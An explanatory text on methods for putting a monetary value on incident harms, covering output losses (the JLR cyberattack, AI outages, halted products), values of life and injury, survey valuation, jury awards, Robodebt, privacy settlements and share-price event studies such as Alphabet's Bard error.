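The most widely quoted figure for the JLR attack, £1.9 billion, comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a British non-profit that rates cyber incidents on a five-point scale by their financial cost and how widely their effects spread. SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre* explains that Category 1 starts at £100 million and Category 5 covers losses above £5 billion. JLR was in Category 3, which runs from £1 billion to £5 billion. National Technology News' *Cyber attacks on M&S and Co-op classified as Category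 2 Systemic Event* describes the CMC's first public assessment, which put the cost of the earlier attacks on the two retailers at £270–440 million.

The CMC aims to publish within 30 days, so it has to estimate much of the loss before it happens. Its range for JLR was £1.6–2.1 billion, spread across more than 5,000 organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* lists business interruption at the victim and its suppliers, incident response and rebuilding IT systems among the costs the CMC counts. According to the CMC statement quoted in *Jaguar Land Rover attack most economically damaging cyber event to hit UK* (Wells, 2025), nearly all of the JLR total came from lost manufacturing output.

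The CMC assumed that JLR's own UK factories lost about 5,000 vehicles a week, costing £108 million in fixed costs and lost profit, or about £21,600 per car, according to NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025). Autocar's *Cyber attack could be costing JLR £5 million a day* put the daily loss across JLR's factories worldwide at about £72 million in revenue and up to £5 million in profit, on 1,000 cars.

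| Measure | Loss per car |
|---|---|
| Revenue | £72,000 |
| Fixed costs and profit | £21,600 |
| Profit alone | Up to £5,000 |

The middle figure is closest to lost output. Revenue includes the cost of steel and parts that JLR did not have to buy, while profit leaves out the cost of workers and machinery that JLR still paid for while they were idle.

The total also depends on how quickly the factories recovered. According to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*, the CMC expected that full production might not return until January 2026. It based that date on JLR's restart after the first Covid-19 lockdown. But JLR (2026) reported that production was back to normal by mid-November 2025.

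At £108 million a week, five weeks without production cost JLR £540 million. If output then rises at a constant rate, the company loses on average half of its normal output until it has recovered. A recovery that takes 13 weeks, until early January, adds about £700 million, while one that takes six weeks, until mid-November, adds about £320 million. The earlier recovery reduces JLR's loss by nearly £400 million, a fifth of the CMC's total, before counting any reduction in the suppliers' losses.

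Official statistics also show a fall in output. ONS first estimated that UK vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6% in September 2025, which took 0.17 percentage points off that month's gross domestic product (GDP) growth. Later ONS data put the fall at 29.5%, followed by growth of 9.6% in October and 25.5% in November. Over those three months, the industry's decline reduced GDP by 0.11% compared with the previous three. UK GDP is roughly £3 trillion a year, or £750 billion a quarter, so the decline comes to about £800 million.

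That figure covers one industry, including makers of vehicle parts but not the metal and plastics firms that supply them. It also excludes the cost of responding to the attack, which JLR put at £196 million for July to September, as WardsAuto reported, and £64 million for the following quarter. Adding these costs brings the total to nearly £1.1 billion. For the total to reach £1.9 billion, other suppliers, dealers and local businesses would need to have lost another £800 million. This is possible, but the early recovery makes a total somewhat below the CMC's range more likely.

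Both £1.1 billion and £1.9 billion fall in Category 3, so the CMC's rating is more robust than its estimate. Leiserson (2025), in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, praised the speed and transparency of the CMC's work but noted that the CMC would still need to validate its first assessments against later data.

Headline GDP would have been a poor way to detect the incident. ONS first reported that the economy shrank by 0.1% in September, then revised this to growth of 0.1%. The revision was larger than the effect of the fall in vehicle production. If the country's costliest recorded cyberattack is hard to see in GDP, an ordinary AI incident is very unlikely to show up there. Analysts need data for the industry or, better, the firm.

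### Outages of AI services

A failure at a large AI provider would resemble the CrowdStrike outage because one supplier serves many customers. The same formula applies, but the baseline has to reflect how much people can still do without the service.

Suppose a company's 100 programmers each produce work worth $100 an hour, and their coding assistant is unavailable for four hours. Their work over those four hours would normally be worth $40,000. If they can work at 80% of their usual speed without the assistant, the company loses only $8,000 of output, and less if they switch to another model or catch up the next day. The loss would be much closer to $40,000 if the company had handed whole tasks to AI agents and no longer had people who could do them. The cost of an hour's outage may therefore rise as firms rely more on agents.

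The provider's accounts are a poor substitute for this calculation because customers who pay a monthly subscription may lose output during an outage without getting a refund, which leaves the provider's revenue unchanged. Usage records are more helpful, but demand for AI services has grown so fast that last month's average will often be too low a baseline. Comparing the outage with the same hours in the weeks before and after would be safer, as long as the analyst excludes from the baseline any surge of postponed work just after the outage and counts it as recapture.

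The JLR incident is the closer model for an agent that damages its user's own systems. An estimate for the Amazon outage described earlier would require data on how many shoppers came back to place their orders.

### Products that are delayed or halted

Lost output is hardest to estimate for a product that never had a normal level of sales. A governance failure can delay a launch, for example when a company dismisses its leadership or loses its funding, and a regulator can halt a product that is already on the market. An estimate for a factory can use last year's production as a baseline, but a new AI model may have only a few weeks of rapid growth to compare with.

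Anthropic's models are a real example of this problem, although the cause was a government decision and not a governance failure at the company. CSIS reports that in 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security sent a letter restricting the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, so abruptly that Anthropic had to cut off access broadly. The original Mythos model shows how little history there may be to extrapolate from. About 50 organisations had access for its first two months, and Anthropic then expanded the number to about 200. Two months later, another increase of 150 would give 350 organisations, while another fourfold increase would give 800. Two data points are too few to determine which projection is right, and access might also have stayed at 200.

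A hypothetical product contributes $10 million of output a month until its maker has to withdraw it for six months. The table shows the output lost in the first year under four assumptions.

| Assumed path without the halt | What happens on return | Lost output |
|---|---|---|
| Steady output, but a fault forces withdrawal after two months | Resumes at $10 million a month | $20 million |
| Steady output | Resumes at $10 million a month | $60 million |
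| 20% growth a month | Jumps to where it would have been | $99 million |
| 20% growth a month | Resumes at $10 million and grows from there | $297 million |

The largest estimate is 15 times the smallest, although the halt length and starting output are the same. In the last case, the product would produce $396 million over the year without the halt and $99 million with it. The gap keeps widening after the product returns, so the estimate also depends on when the analyst stops counting.

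Those totals are for the product alone. If customers move three-quarters of the work to equally good products from other companies, society loses only a quarter as much. If the halt prevents an incident, the harm avoided must also be subtracted, and for a dangerous product it may exceed the lost output.

Some evidence can narrow the range. Signed contracts are better evidence than sales targets, and forecasts written before the halt are better than those written afterwards for a claim. Limits on computing capacity can rule out the steepest growth paths. An analyst can also look at how similar products grew after launch, as long as the comparison includes products that failed.

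These methods fail if the starting figures are false. The AI software seller iLearningEngines collapsed, and its former executives face fraud charges. Projecting its reported revenue forward would imply that the collapse caused a large loss of output. If the prosecutors are right that nearly all of that revenue was invented, most of the output never existed. The real loss would be much smaller, mainly what the company's staff would have produced while they looked for other work.

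## Pricing deaths, injuries and other harm that has no market price

Almost everyone thinks a death costs more than the output the person would have gone on to produce. Counting only that output would put the cost of a retired person's death at zero. Pain, grief, a false accusation of fraud and a polluted coastline are also hard to price, because nobody buys or sells them. To value such harms, economists either infer a value from choices people already make or ask people what they would pay to prevent the harm.

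### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total amount people would pay, judging by their choices, for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. Many estimates come from wages. Suppose two jobs require the same skills, but one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers each year and pays $1,300 a year more. For every 10,000 people in the riskier job, employers pay an extra $13 million a year and one more worker dies on average, which implies a VSL of $13 million.

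VSL = extra pay ÷ extra risk = $1,300 ÷ (1/10,000) = $13 million

Each of these workers has accepted a very small risk of death for $1,300. The value of a statistical life (VSL) scales that price up to one expected death, so the $13 million is not an amount for which any of them agreed to die.

Real jobs differ in more than their danger, so economists collect data on thousands of workers and fit an equation such as

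annual wage = a + b × annual risk of death + c × other characteristics

where the other characteristics include education, experience and industry. The number b is the VSL. If dangerous jobs are also dirty and the equation ignores dirt, b will be too high. If the people who take those jobs fear death less than most, don't know the risk or have no other offers, b will be lower than what most people would pay.

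The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The 56% increase comes from rising prices and incomes, not from new evidence about how people treat risk. Other agencies use different values. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines have long recommended $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $12 million at 2025 prices.

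Agencies have also disagreed about age. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and went back to one value for everybody.

### Injuries as lost years of health

For injuries, economists often use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in full health as 1, a year in poorer health as a fraction, and death as 0. The fractions come from surveys. If respondents consider ten years with chronic back pain as good as eight years in full health, a year with that pain counts as 0.8. Someone who lives with it for 40 years loses 8 QALYs.

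An analyst can convert this to dollars by dividing the VSL by the number of years a typical person has left. If that is 40 years, a VSL of $14.2 million comes to $355,000 a year, so the back injury costs $2.84 million. US transport analysts use a shortcut based on the same idea. They count a "serious" injury as 10.5% of a death and a "critical" one as 59.3%, or about $8.4 million.

A well-known flaw of QALYs is that they make saving a disabled person's life appear worth less than saving someone else's, because each year of that person's life might count as only 0.6. Using a single VSL for everyone avoids this, which is a good reason to use a VSL for deaths and QALYs for injuries.

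### The Exxon Valdez survey

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Most Americans would never have visited the sound, but many cared that it was damaged. Economists call this concern passive-use value. It doesn't show up in what people buy, so researchers have to use surveys to measure it. In the usual method, contingent valuation, they describe a harm and a programme that would prevent it, then ask respondents whether they would pay a stated price for the programme.

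The State of Alaska commissioned such a survey for its case against Exxon, and it remains the main precedent for basing a damage claim on survey answers. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes 18 months of preparation, including six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a random national sample and spoke to 1,043 people, a response rate of 75.2%. They spent nearly half of each 40-minute interview explaining the spill and a plan for two Coast Guard ships to escort every tanker through the sound for ten years. Respondents then said whether they would vote for the plan if it cost their household a one-time tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, assigned at random. Support was 67% at $10 and 34% at $120. Interviewers followed up by asking about a higher or lower amount.

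When two designs were reasonable, the researchers chose the one likely to give the lower figure. For example, they showed no photographs of oiled birds and counted "not sure" as a no. Even so, the same answers support quite different totals.

| Statistic | Per household | National total |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $30.30 | $2.8 billion |
| Lowest average consistent with the votes | $53.60 | $4.87 billion |
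| Average from a fitted curve | $79.20 | $7.19 billion |

The median amount that households would pay is roughly the highest tax that would win a majority. Total damage is the sum of every household's loss, so the average is the right statistic for calculating it. If three households would pay $0, $30 and $210, their total loss is $240, but three times the median is $90. The original report used the median and called its $2.8 billion estimate a lower bound. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012) compares this figure with the $4 million that economists on the other side of the debate estimated for lost recreation.

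Exxon settled, so no court ruled on the survey. Carson puts the settlement at about $3 billion, close to the survey's figure, but about $2 billion of that was Exxon's own spending on response and restoration, and about $1 billion was payment for damage to natural resources. The survey may well have influenced the negotiations, but the match between the two totals is weak evidence that it measured the loss correctly.

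### Do the answers depend on the size of the harm?

Exxon sponsored research attacking the method, and the US government appointed a panel to evaluate it, led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. The most damaging result before the panel came from a survey in which people would pay, on average, as much to save 2,000 birds from dying in oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. Critics concluded that respondents were paying for a "warm glow", the pleasant feeling of supporting a good cause, and that the survey did not measure how much they valued the birds themselves.

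Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, took this seriously but noted that the survey had described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", which may have made the programmes sound nearly the same. They also found evidence that people promise more than they pay. In a Montana experiment, more people offered money to protect two rivers when the question was hypothetical than when they had to pay at once, though those who offered money offered similar amounts in both cases. And a household that says it would pay $50 to prevent one oil spill can't pay $50 for every environmental problem in the country.

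The panel nevertheless concluded that a survey meeting strict conditions could be "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". Researchers should draw a random sample, preferably interview people face to face, frame the question as a vote on a tax, and remind respondents of other uses for their money and of similar places that remain unharmed. The panel would judge a survey unreliable if many people refused to answer, if respondents misunderstood the task, or if their answers did not vary adequately with the size of the harm.

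The Exxon Valdez survey met most of these conditions, but it gives only indirect evidence that people would pay more to prevent a larger spill. Carson and colleagues found that respondents who expected a worse spill than the last one would pay more, and those who doubted that the escort ships would work would pay less. But people who expect worse spills may differ in other ways from those who don't. The survey described the same spill to everyone, whereas a proper test would describe a small spill to one random group and a large spill to another.

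Nearly 20 years after the panel reported, Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, called the method "hopeless" and argued that respondents made up their answers on the spot. Carson countered that a yes-or-no question about a tax gives people the same reasons to answer truthfully as a real ballot, if they believe the government might act on the result. Economists, including Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, still disagree about what the panel's wording requires for an adequate response to size. If people would pay $20 to save 2,000 birds and $25 to save 200,000, the amount rises with the number of birds, but whether it rises enough depends on how quickly concern for additional birds ought to fade.

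Civic harm from AI would be even harder to survey. Researchers can count dead birds, but they have no equivalent count for a deepfake that misleads voters, and supporters of the candidate it helped may not regard the result as harm. A survey could ask people to vote on a tax for detecting such fakes, but their answers would show how much they value the detection programme and reveal little about the damage from a particular fake. The method suits cases where researchers can describe the injury precisely and most people agree that it is an injury.

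### A fatal crash in Florida

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, turned on. According to Electrek, he bent down to find a dropped phone, and the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph, then hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

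In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash. The jury set compensation at $35 million for the mother, $24 million for the father and $70 million for Angulo, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

| | Benavides Leon's death | Angulo's injuries |
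|---|---|---|
| Agency value, 2025 | $14.2 million | $8.4 million if "critical" |
| Jury's full compensation | $59 million | $70 million |
| Tesla's share | $19.5 million | $23.1 million |

The widely reported total of $243 million consists of Tesla's two shares of the compensation plus $200 million in punitive damages. It overstates the harm because punitive damages are meant to punish, although it also leaves out two-thirds of the compensation. The full $129 million in compensation is the right figure to compare with the agency values, since dividing the fault does not reduce the harm. It is nearly six times the agencies' $22.6 million for the two victims.

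Both figures can be right, because the $59 million was for the parents' pain and suffering, whereas the VSL reflects what people would pay to reduce risks to their own lives. The jury could also award more for Angulo's injury than for Benavides Leon's death because only Angulo was alive to be compensated for his own loss. The agency method never values an injury above a death.

The agency value is more useful than a jury award for deciding what a manufacturer should have spent on prevention, because an award comes from one case that went badly enough to reach trial. A lawyer for the plaintiffs, quoted by DW, said Tesla designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but chose not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere. If restricting Autopilot to those highways would prevent ten deaths among a million cars, the restriction is worth up to $142 a car, counting only the deaths.

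Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, but Tesla has appealed, so it may not stand. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* says the company had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. The $60 million is what the plaintiffs would have accepted to avoid the risk of losing, so it is not a valuation of the harm either.

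### False debts in Australia and the Netherlands

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people that they had to repay welfare benefits. Its scheme, known as Robodebt, took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have hidden A$1,000 of income every fortnight while unemployed.

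Robodebt was automated, but it was not AI in today's sense, since its central error came from a division that anyone could do by hand. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal came closer, because the tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which claims to check, with nationality as one of the factors. Officials and the law caused much of the remaining harm by making claimants repay whole allowances over small errors.

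The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The money collected was a transfer, which refunds reversed, but they did not undo the distress of being accused, the hours spent disputing the debt or the damage to people's health. A first settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, to the refunds, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The two settlement amounts come to roughly A$1,350 per person.

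QALYs give a rough check on that amount. If a false debt reduced a person's quality of life by 0.05 for a year, and a QALY is worth A$200,000, the loss is A$10,000 per person, or A$4.3 billion in all. If the reduction was 0.01, the loss is A$2,000 per person, or about A$870 million in all. Nobody measured these reductions at the time, and the worst cases are hidden in an average. A public inquiry heard from families of people who died by suicide after receiving debt notices, and any death that the scheme caused would need a separate value.

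Dutch parents received at least €30,000 each, although this also covers money they had repaid. The gap with Australia partly reflects the Dutch parents' bigger debts and longer hardship, but also what each government was willing to pay. Compensation schemes are therefore poor evidence of the harm, though they are decent evidence of the cost to a government.

### Loss of privacy

Facebook used face recognition to suggest names for people in users' photographs, and Illinois users sued because it had not obtained the consent that state law requires. A judge approved a $650 million settlement in 2021. Nearly seven million people were eligible, so the settlement came to about $93 per person. Fewer than a quarter filed a claim, and they received around $400 each. The law allows $1,000 or more per violation, but none of these figures measures what the users lost.

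A survey could try to put a price on a loss of privacy, but the result would depend on how it asked. Someone who would pay only $5 to keep their face out of a database might demand $100 to let a company add it. Arrow and colleagues acknowledged that, for harm already done, the correct measure is the compensation people would require. They still recommended asking what people would pay, because they expected inflated answers to a question about compensation. This is a serious compromise for privacy, since it treats people as buying something the law may already give them.

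Vendor's failure, as described, injured nobody, so these methods add nothing to its cost. If the agent had also exposed the personal details of 10 million people, a survey value of $5 per person would add $50 million, and a value of $50 per person would add $500 million, far more than the customers' repair bills and missed sales combined.

### Income, small harms and catastrophes

People with more money will pay more for safety, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises with income. If it rises in proportion, a country with a tenth of US income has a VSL of about $1.4 million. The same AI failure then appears to do a tenth as much damage there as in the United States, which many people find repugnant.

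Economists reply that the value of a statistical life (VSL) describes how people trade money for safety and is not a judgement of their worth. A government that applied the US VSL in a poor country could force people to buy safety with money they need for food. Within a country, agencies avoid valuing poor people's lives less by using one VSL for everyone. Analysts can also give more weight to each dollar that a poor person loses. If a dollar matters ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income, the weighted values of the two lives are equal. The argument about food is good when the people at risk pay for their own protection, but much weaker when a foreign company caused the deaths and would pay.

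Small harms to millions of people are hard to total accurately. If an AI service wastes $2 worth of time for each of 100 million people, the loss is $200 million, even though no individual would bother to complain. Economists generally accept such totals, and the VSL also adds up tiny risks across many people. But surveys can't reliably distinguish a $2 loss from a $3 loss, and that one-dollar error changes the total by $100 million. Measuring the lost time directly would provide much better evidence.

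The VSL does not give a meaningful price for a very large catastrophe, because it is based on what people would pay to reduce small risks of death. Most people who would pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk could not pay $1.42 million to remove a 1-in-10 risk. Multiplying a VSL of $14.2 million by the 340 million people in the United States gives about $4.8 quadrillion, roughly 160 times the country's annual output.

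Analysts usually price a possible AI disaster by valuing the risk in advance instead of the deaths afterwards. If a million people each face a one-in-a-million chance of dying in the same disaster this year, the expected loss is one death, or $14.2 million. Each person would have to pay only $14.20 to remove the risk, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) still applies. The VSL fails when the risk to each person is large, whatever the number of deaths. Even for small risks, the calculation treats a million deaths in one disaster as no worse than a million deaths in separate accidents, although the disaster would also destroy families, hospitals and much of the economy that the survivors depend on. Analysts can add some of the lost output, but for such risks the probability and the number of deaths are more informative than a dollar total, and some AI laws set their thresholds in deaths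 as well as dollars.

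## Turning a fall in share price into a damage figure

Vendor's shares fell by 4% on the day its AI agent failed, cutting $2 billion from the company's $50 billion value. That is 20 times what its customers spent on repairs and lost in wrong payments. But the whole stock market fell that day, so Vendor would have lost some of the $2 billion anyway. An event study estimates how much of the fall was due to news of the failure.

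*Event Studies*, a textbook chapter, traces the method to a 1933 paper, and economists have since applied it to events ranging from stock splits to product recalls. An analyst needs only a date and some share prices, whereas measuring customers' losses requires invoices or a survey. Share prices are also harder for managers to manipulate than profit figures. The method measures only the private loss to the company's shareholders.

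### From a date to a dollar figure

An event study starts with the day investors learned of the incident, which may be long after the harm began. AI incident databases are often too vague to identify that day, and even an exact date may be that of the harm rather than the news. Vendor's case is simpler if we assume that its agent failed overnight and the news was out before trading began.

The analyst then estimates what the shares would have done without the news. The usual tool is the market model, a straight line fitted to the share's past daily returns:

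share's return = a + b × market's return + error

Here a is the share's own trend, b is its sensitivity to the market, and the error is everything else that moves the price on a given day. Published studies fit the line to between 90 and 250 trading days. Many leave a gap before the event so that leaked news doesn't affect the estimate. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) used 250 days and stopped 50 days before each event.

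Suppose Vendor's shares have no trend and a sensitivity of 1.2, so they typically fall by 1.2% when the market falls by 1%. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return.

expected return = 0 + 1.2 × (−1%) = −1.2%

abnormal return = −4% − (−1.2%) = −2.8%

shareholders' loss = 2.8% × $50 billion = $1.4 billion

The market value in the last line has to be the value before the news. Simpler baselines would give a larger loss:

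| Assumption about the day without the news | Expected return | Abnormal return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares would not have moved | 0% | −4% | $2 billion |
| Shares would have matched the market | −1% | −3% | $1.5 billion |
| Market model with a sensitivity of 1.2 | −1.2% | −2.8% | $1.4 billion |

The last two estimates are close because the market moved so little. If it had fallen by 5%, they would have differed by one percentage point, or $500 million.

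Researchers often add two more terms to the model, one for the difference in returns between small and large companies and one for the difference between shares that are cheap and expensive relative to the company's accounting value. An analyst can also use an index of the company's own industry, which removes the effect of news that affects all software firms, but the incident may move that index as well. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) illustrates this with the chipmakers Intel and AMD. If bad news from Intel lifts AMD's shares, an index that includes AMD rises, and Intel's fall looks worse than it was. If Vendor's failure raised its industry index by 0.5%, and Vendor normally moved one for one with that index, the estimated loss would be $250 million too high.

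Debt makes percentage falls in share price harder to compare between companies. If two companies have businesses worth $75 billion each, but one has no debt and the other owes $25 billion, the same $1.4 billion loss is 1.9% of the first company's share value and 2.8% of the second's. Dollar losses are the better comparison because the percentage depends on both the incident and how the company finances itself. However, the dollar loss in share value leaves out any loss to lenders, which matters when a company is close to bankruptcy.

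One day may also be too short. CrowdStrike's shares fell by about 11% on the Friday of its faulty update in July 2024 and by another 13% on the Monday, as the scale of the disruption became clear. A one-day study would have recorded less than half of the two-day fall of 23%. Analysts therefore often add up the abnormal returns over several days to get a cumulative abnormal return. But a longer window also lets in more unrelated news and ordinary fluctuation.

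### How much of the fall could be chance

Share prices move every day for reasons that nobody can identify. Suppose that Vendor's daily returns usually differ from the market model's prediction with a standard deviation of 2%. The t-statistic compares the abnormal return with this noise:

t = −2.8% ÷ 2% = −1.4

By convention, a result is statistically significant at the 5% level if t is beyond about 1.96 in either direction. Vendor's result falls well short. If the daily noise is normally distributed, the shares' return differs from the expected return by 2.8% or more on about 16% of days when nothing has happened, or about 40 trading days a year.

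The 95% confidence interval leads to the same conclusion in dollars:

−2.8% ± 1.96 × 2% = −6.72% to +1.12%

For a company worth $50 billion, that range runs from a loss of $3.36 billion to a gain of $0.56 billion. The range includes zero, so ordinary trading could account for the whole fall.

The failure may still have cost shareholders money. Brav and Heaton point out in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation* that studies of a single firm have low statistical power, so they often miss real effects. With Vendor's figures, the test would find a significant fall only 29% of the time if the failure truly reduced the company's value by 2.8%. It would miss a true loss of $1 billion about five times out of six. The loss would have to be $2.8 billion, or 5.6% of the company's value, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

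Low power also makes significant estimates too large. Vendor's abnormal return is significant only if it is −3.92% or lower, so a true effect of −2.8% passes the test only when chance makes the fall look worse. The average significant estimate would be about −5.2%, or $2.6 billion, nearly twice the true loss. Dove, Heath and Heaton (2019), in *Bias-Corrected Estimation of Price Impact in Securities Litigation*, found that single-firm studies systematically overestimate the effect on a firm's value for this reason. They derived corrections from the actual distribution of daily returns, which has more extreme days than the normal distribution assumed here.

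Publishing a damage figure only when it is statistically significant therefore leads to published figures that are too high, while treating every insignificant result as zero misses most losses of Vendor's size. It is better to publish every estimate with its interval. Vendor's interval is nearly $4 billion wide, which reflects how little one day's trading reveals about one company.

The smallest one-day loss that can pass the test also grows in proportion to the company's value, as the table shows for shares with the same 2% standard deviation.

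| Company's market value | Smallest loss that passes the test |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | $39 million |
| $50 billion | $1.96 billion |
| $3 trillion | $118 billion |

If Vendor had to repay its customers' entire $100 million gross loss, the payment would be 0.2% of its value, too small for any event study to detect. At the largest technology companies, an incident could cost shareholders tens of billions of dollars without the share price falling further than it does on an ordinary bad day. Unlisted companies have no daily share price to study.

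### What the price has to mean

Even a precise estimate would measure only a change in price. To treat that change as a loss caused by the incident, an analyst has to assume that investors understood the news and reacted quickly, that they had not expected it, and that nothing else important happened at the same time.

The first assumption is a version of the efficient markets hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect all public information. This is a strong assumption for an AI failure, since few investors know how often a given system fails or how easily customers could replace it. According to a summary of event-study research on Oxford Law Blogs (2016), the method can show that a price movement is statistically significant but not that it was rational. If investors panicked, the $1.4 billion figure measures their reaction rather than the damage to the company.

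Checking whether the price recovers is a weak test, because noise accumulates with the square root of time. The standard deviation of Vendor's abnormal return grows from 2% over one day to about 9%, or $4.5 billion, over 20 trading days. A complete recovery of $1.4 billion, or a further fall of the same size, would be impossible to tell from chance.

Expectations can make the fall too small. Suppose that investors already thought there was a 30% chance of a failure like this one, and that it would cost shareholders $2 billion. The price would already be $600 million lower before anything went wrong, and the news would take off only the remaining $1.4 billion. In general,

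fall on the day = (1 − probability already expected) × full loss

Some evidence suggests that investors do price AI risks in advance. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) compares how shares in companies with high and low ESG scores performed in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. These scores rate how well a company handles environmental, social and governance matters. With controls for how much each company stood to gain from AI, shares in low-scoring companies trailed those in high-scoring ones by 4 percentage points. The gap came mostly from the social part of the scores, and within it from data privacy and security.

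These companies had not had an incident, so the 4 points can't be the cost of one. They do suggest that the shares of a company with a poor reputation for handling data may fall less after an incident, because they were already cheaper. But two weeks is a long window, and companies with different ESG scores also differ in many other ways.

Ceccarelli and Wang also found that the price of insuring against large falls in these shares rose, and concluded that investors were demanding a higher return for holding them. A damage figure based on share prices may therefore include more than lost profits. If investors expect Vendor to earn $2.5 billion a year forever and require a return of 5%, the company is worth $50 billion. If the failure leads them to require 5.15%, its value falls to about $48.5 billion, even though they still expect the same profits. Shareholders who sell that day lose money,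 but the $1.5 billion fall will not appear as a loss in Vendor's accounts.

### Alphabet's fall after the Bard error

The remaining assumption, that no other news arrived at the same time, does not hold for the best-known share price figure attached to an AI error. On February 6, 2023, Google announced its chatbot Bard and published an advertisement in which Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had taken those in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on February 8. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8% that day, and news reports around the world described a $100 billion error.

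The fall was too large to be ordinary daily variation. The US market fell about 1.1% that day. If Alphabet had a market sensitivity of 1.1 and a daily standard deviation of 2%, both reasonable values for the time, its abnormal return was about −6.5% and its t-statistic about −3.2. Alphabet's market value was almost $1.4 trillion, so the abnormal loss was around $90 billion.

The cause of the fall is hard to determine. On February 7, Microsoft had presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology, a direct threat to Google's main source of income. On February 8, within hours of the Reuters report, Google held an event in Paris about AI in its own search engine, and many viewers thought it offered little. Alphabet's shares had also risen by more than 4% on February 7, so part of the next day's fall may have been investors changing their minds about that gain. The shares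 fell again on February 9, by more than 4%, although there was no new error.

Minute-by-minute prices can help separate the effects of two pieces of news that arrive hours apart, but not when investors are still digesting both. Standard event studies can't reliably separate the effects of news that arrives together, according to Oxford Law Blogs. In a study of many companies, unrelated good and bad news tends to average out, but Brav and Heaton stress that this doesn't happen in a study of one company.

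The size of the fall is a reason to doubt that the error caused all of it. A wrong answer about a telescope in an advertisement costs a company practically nothing directly. It could take $90 billion off Alphabet's value only if investors saw it as evidence that Google might lose its hold on search, and they had several other reasons to worry about that on the same day. The $90 billion is a decent estimate of how investors' valuation of Alphabet changed on February 8, but there is no good way to tell how much of it the error caused, and it may be a small part.

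Vendor's share price fell too little to distinguish the fall from noise, although it had only one plausible cause, whereas Alphabet's fall was clearly not noise but had several.

### Event studies of cyber incidents

Averaging over many incidents reduces both problems. If each company's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2%, the average for 100 unrelated companies has a standard deviation of only 0.2%. But the result describes the average company in the sample, which may be nothing like Vendor.

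Of the events that resemble AI incidents, cyber incidents provide the largest samples. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, started with 106,248 newswire headlines, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and checked the rest by hand. This left 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The average abnormal return over a three-day window was −0.89% without adjusting for the market, and −0.74% after adjusting for the market, company size and the relative cheapness of the shares.

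The falls in share price convert to an apparent loss of $277 billion, or $25 billion a year. The median loss per incident was $123 million, but the average works out to about $1.7 billion, so a few very large companies must account for most of the total.

Before two further corrections, the study's t-statistics run from −1.86 to −2.58. The researchers describe this as significance well below the 1% level, but only the strongest of the six results reaches that level. The first correction is for news days. Share prices swing more on those days, so a standard deviation estimated from quiet months makes the result look too certain. The second is for similarity between the companies. Many are technology firms whose shares move together, so 126 incidents carry less information than 126 unrelated events would. In a sample this size, even an average correlation of 0.012 makes the standard error about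 1.6 times as large under the formula they used.

With both corrections, no t-statistic was stronger than −1.23. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports the same result.

The correction for similarity may be too severe, because statisticians developed it mainly for events that affect several companies on the same day, and these incidents are spread over almost nine years. But most of the change comes from the correction for volatile news days, which is hard to object to. In the market-adjusted results, correcting for similarity alone leaves t-statistics of about −2.1 and −1.8. Correcting for volatile news days as well shrinks them to about −1.2 and −1.0.

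The study's best estimate is still a fall in share price of about 0.8% after a cyber incident, and the corrected t-statistic implies an interval of very roughly −2.2% to +0.5%. Because that interval includes zero, nobody should quote the $277 billion as a measured loss, but the study does not show that cyber incidents are harmless to shareholders either.

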